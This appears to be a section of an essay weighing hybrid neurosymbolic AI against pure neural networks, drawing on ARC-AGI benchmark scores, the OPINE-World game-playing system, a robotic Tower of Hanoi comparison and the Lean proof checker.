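Later systems have scored far higher than any of these. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), quotes ARC Prize, which runs the tests, as giving OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 95.8%.

| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | 13.33% | Public |
| Das and colleagues' hybrid | 24.4% | Public |
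| The same hybrid with Berman's solver | 30.8% | Public |
| AlexNot with NVARC | 31.53% | Contest leaderboard |
| Coding agents on an open model | 87.22% | Contest leaderboard |
| Winner of the 2026 contest | 91.25% | Private |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | ARC Prize's evaluation |

The scores aren't strictly comparable. The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes three test sets of 120 puzzles each. Anyone can download the public set, so its puzzles may be in a language model's training data. The live contest leaderboard uses a semi-private set, which a few outside companies may have seen, and the final contest results use a private one. Contest entries also have to run offline on limited hardware, while GPT-6.2 Astra runs in OpenAI's data centres. But these differences are much too small to explain the gap between 24.4% and 95.8%.

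This is roughly what Sutton would predict. The hand-designed patterns improved on the language model they were built around, but better language models made that improvement irrelevant within about a year. Das and colleagues note that later systems have surpassed their scores.

However, the best contest entries still use explicit programs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes the coding agents in the table, which run on Qwen, an open family of language models developed in China. Several agents independently write and test candidate programs for transforming the grids, and another agent inspects and revises their solutions. Nobody gave the agents a list of 22 patterns. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices rather than any single component, so we can't tell from the score how much running programs contributed.

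*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles, a year after NVARC won the contest with 24.03%.

### Games with unknown rules

The third version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games with no explanation of the rules or the goal. A player has to find out what each action does, guess how to win, and then do it. Scores depend on how many levels a system completes and how many actions it needs compared with people.

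Here the results depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and sends its actions back. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. The gap was larger for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, whose best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%. Constantin (2026) credits the higher figure to the harness in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

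The adapted harness lets the model reuse more of its own work, but gives it no knowledge of the games, such as rules or objects, and no planner. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how it differs from the standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

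The adapted harness helped most when the model did little reasoning. At low effort, it raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 17.5% to 98.0%. It usually lowered the cost too, because the model didn't have to work things out again. At high effort, the whole test cost $18,817 instead of $40,705.

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote notes in its own compact notation, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) finds it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of the world, but says the key question is how robust this ability is.

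The same network writes and reads these notes, and nothing forces its next action to agree with them, so they aren't a separate structure like DeepProbLog's rules. In another experiment, ARC Prize let the model run its own code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, added others for combat and moving patrols, and wrote a script to compare its predictions with what happened. Here a computer does carry out the rules exactly. Both cases support Marcus's view that symbols are useful for this kind of problem, and Sutton's view that people don't need to supply them.

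Extra components can also hurt performance. ARC Prize describes an early contest entry whose best run on the games had all its extra components turned off.

### OPINE-World

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) builds a more structured player for the same games. Like Wong and colleagues' Model Synthesis Architecture, the player has a language model write a program for each new situation, but it also checks the program against everything observed so far.

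The system first turns each screen into a list of objects with types and properties. It keeps notes in English about possible rules and goals, and writes a Python program that predicts the effect of every action. If a prediction is wrong, the language model revises the program until it reproduces all the recorded moves. A planner then uses the program to search for a sequence of actions that should win. If there isn't one, or if the plan fails, the system has to explore.

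To decide what to explore, it counts the effects of each action on each type of object. Suppose a player tries to move right ten times, and moves six times but stays put four times. The games contain no randomness, so this mixture must mean that the current description leaves something out. The missing condition here is whether there is a wall to the right. The system scores its uncertainty about an action in a given situation as

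$$1 - \frac{s}{n+1}$$

where *n* is the number of observations and *s* is how many had the most common effect. For all ten moves together, this gives 1 − 6/11, or 0.45. If the system separates open spaces from walls, the uncertainty falls to 1 − 6/7 = 0.14 for the six open spaces and 1 − 4/5 = 0.20 for the four walls. It can then spend its actions on something it understands less well.

OPINE-World raised Claude Opus 4.8's score on the 25 public games from 1.5% to 78.4% and GPT-5.5's from 0.5% to 84.3%. Much of the gain may come from giving the models memory and the ability to run code, since another agent in the comparison reached 63.7% with GPT-5.5.

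Without the uncertainty counts, Claude's score fell to 58.2%. In the nine games where this changed the number of completed levels most clearly, the reduced system discovered 449 different effects of its actions, compared with 920 for the full system. It correctly modelled 96.4% of those it discovered, so it failed mostly because it never tried the right things, not because it couldn't explain what it saw. With 400 actions per game, adding random moves gave a score of 39.5%, compared with 53.0% for the system without the counts.

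### Prescribed program structure

Courtis and colleagues also tested whether it helps to tell the language model how to organise its program. They gave several versions of the system the same recorded play from one game, then measured how often the finished programs predicted new moves exactly:

| Version | Correct predictions | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, which groups rules by object where the counts support it | 83.9% | ±9.3 |
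| One function for all the rules | 73.2% | ±16.5 |
| No required structure and no counts | 71.6% | ±11.9 |
| No lasting notes in English | 66.9% | ±18.5 |
| Separate rules required for each type of object | 64.4% | ±23.6 |

Requiring separate rules for each type of object gave the lowest average, even though this structure resembles the reusable parts that many hybrids rely on. Courtis and colleagues explain that the objects in this game affect each other so much that their rules are hard to separate. The differences between the lower four versions are small compared with the spread, so the experiment shows that this structure didn't help, but not that it did harm. We also can't judge from one game how often such a structure would suit others.

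A good structure made programs easier to repair. When the researchers changed how the doors in the game moved, the full system changed 4.8 lines of code on average, compared with 229.6 for the version with separate rules for each type and 314.4 for the version with a single function. The advantage was much smaller when they changed a timer that affected the whole game.

OPINE-World cost $17,334 to run on 25 games with GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games for about the same cost, with no scaffolding beyond the adapted harness. The games were different, and GPT-5.5 is a much weaker model, but the comparison suggests that the best models now do some of what OPINE-World adds on their own. Courtis and colleagues' main results use older models, so we can't tell whether the uncertainty counts would still help a newer one.

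### A robot and the Tower of Hanoi

Some of the strongest recent evidence for hybrids comes from robotics. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared a hybrid with vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are large networks that turn images and instructions directly into movements. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, which involves moving a stack of pieces from one place to another, one at a time, without putting a larger piece on a smaller one.

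The hybrid plans with symbols and uses a learned network to control the arm. According to Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance*, it succeeded in 95% of attempts at the three-block puzzle used in training, while standard VLAs succeeded in 34%. On a four-block puzzle that neither had trained on, the hybrid succeeded in 78% of attempts and the VLAs in none.

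Longer puzzles offer more chances to drop a block, so some decline is inevitable. The shortest solution takes 7 moves with three blocks and 15 with four. If each move succeeds independently and the robot follows the shortest plan, a 95% success rate on the smaller puzzle implies

$$0.95^{15/7} \approx 0.90$$

on the larger one. The hybrid's 78% is somewhat below this, so the fourth block caused some additional trouble. The same calculation for the VLAs gives only about 10%. A VLA that understood the larger puzzle perfectly but was just as clumsy would still have failed most of the time. Its score of zero is therefore weaker evidence of a failure to generalise than it looks.

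The comparison is also uneven because the two systems had different knowledge. The hybrid's planner works from an explicit description of each possible action's conditions and effects. Adding a block changes the starting position and the goal but not these rules, so a standard planner can find the solution. A VLA has to learn both the rules and the movements from demonstrations. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, welcomes the result but acknowledges that the hybrid is purpose-built and that a general system would have to work out for itself what each new task requires.

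Duggan and colleagues trained the hybrid in 34 minutes, using about 1% of the energy needed to fine-tune an existing VLA for the task, which took more than a day and a half. This comparison leaves out the much larger amount of energy used to create the VLA, as well as the work of designing a hybrid for one puzzle. The hybrid could easily be the better choice for a factory robot that repeats the same kind of task for years, but the design work matters much more for a household robot that meets a new task every day.

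In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a general-purpose model trained on images and text looks for the few facts that matter for a household task and writes them down for a planner. The system completed 90.3% to 99.5% of tasks in two simulated environments, and small models with the planner were more reliable than much larger ones acting directly. The planner still needs correct rules for the available actions, which are easier to get in a simulator than in a real kitchen.

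### Proof checkers

AI systems produced many computer-checked proofs in 2026, including proofs of famous open problems. The checker is usually Lean, a programming language in which proofs are written as code. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. This checking is a very strict form of explicit structure, but how much it contributes depends on when the system uses it.

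Lean can guide the search for a proof. In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a network proposes steps, Lean checks them, and the network learns from proofs that succeed. A language model can also draft a proof and use Lean's error messages to try again. In both cases, Lean's checks show which attempts are failing much sooner than a person could.

In other cases, a language model finds the proof in ordinary mathematical language, and a person or program then translates it into Lean. The checker confirms that the proof is correct but does not help find it. Because the finished Lean code looks much the same either way, counting a proof as evidence for hybrids requires knowing how the system found it, and ideally how often the same model succeeds without the checker.

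A model trained with Lean may also rely on it less later. If the model learned from checked proofs which arguments work, the checker has influenced every proof it writes, including those it writes without tools. Such a model is hard to classify as either a pure network or a hybrid.

Mathematics is also unusually well suited to automated checking, because a formal statement specifies exactly what counts as a solution. Lean can check a proof without anyone reading it, but someone still has to read the statement, because Lean can't determine whether it expresses what mathematicians meant to ask. Similarly, DeepProbLog can't determine whether its symbol for 4 refers to images of 4s.
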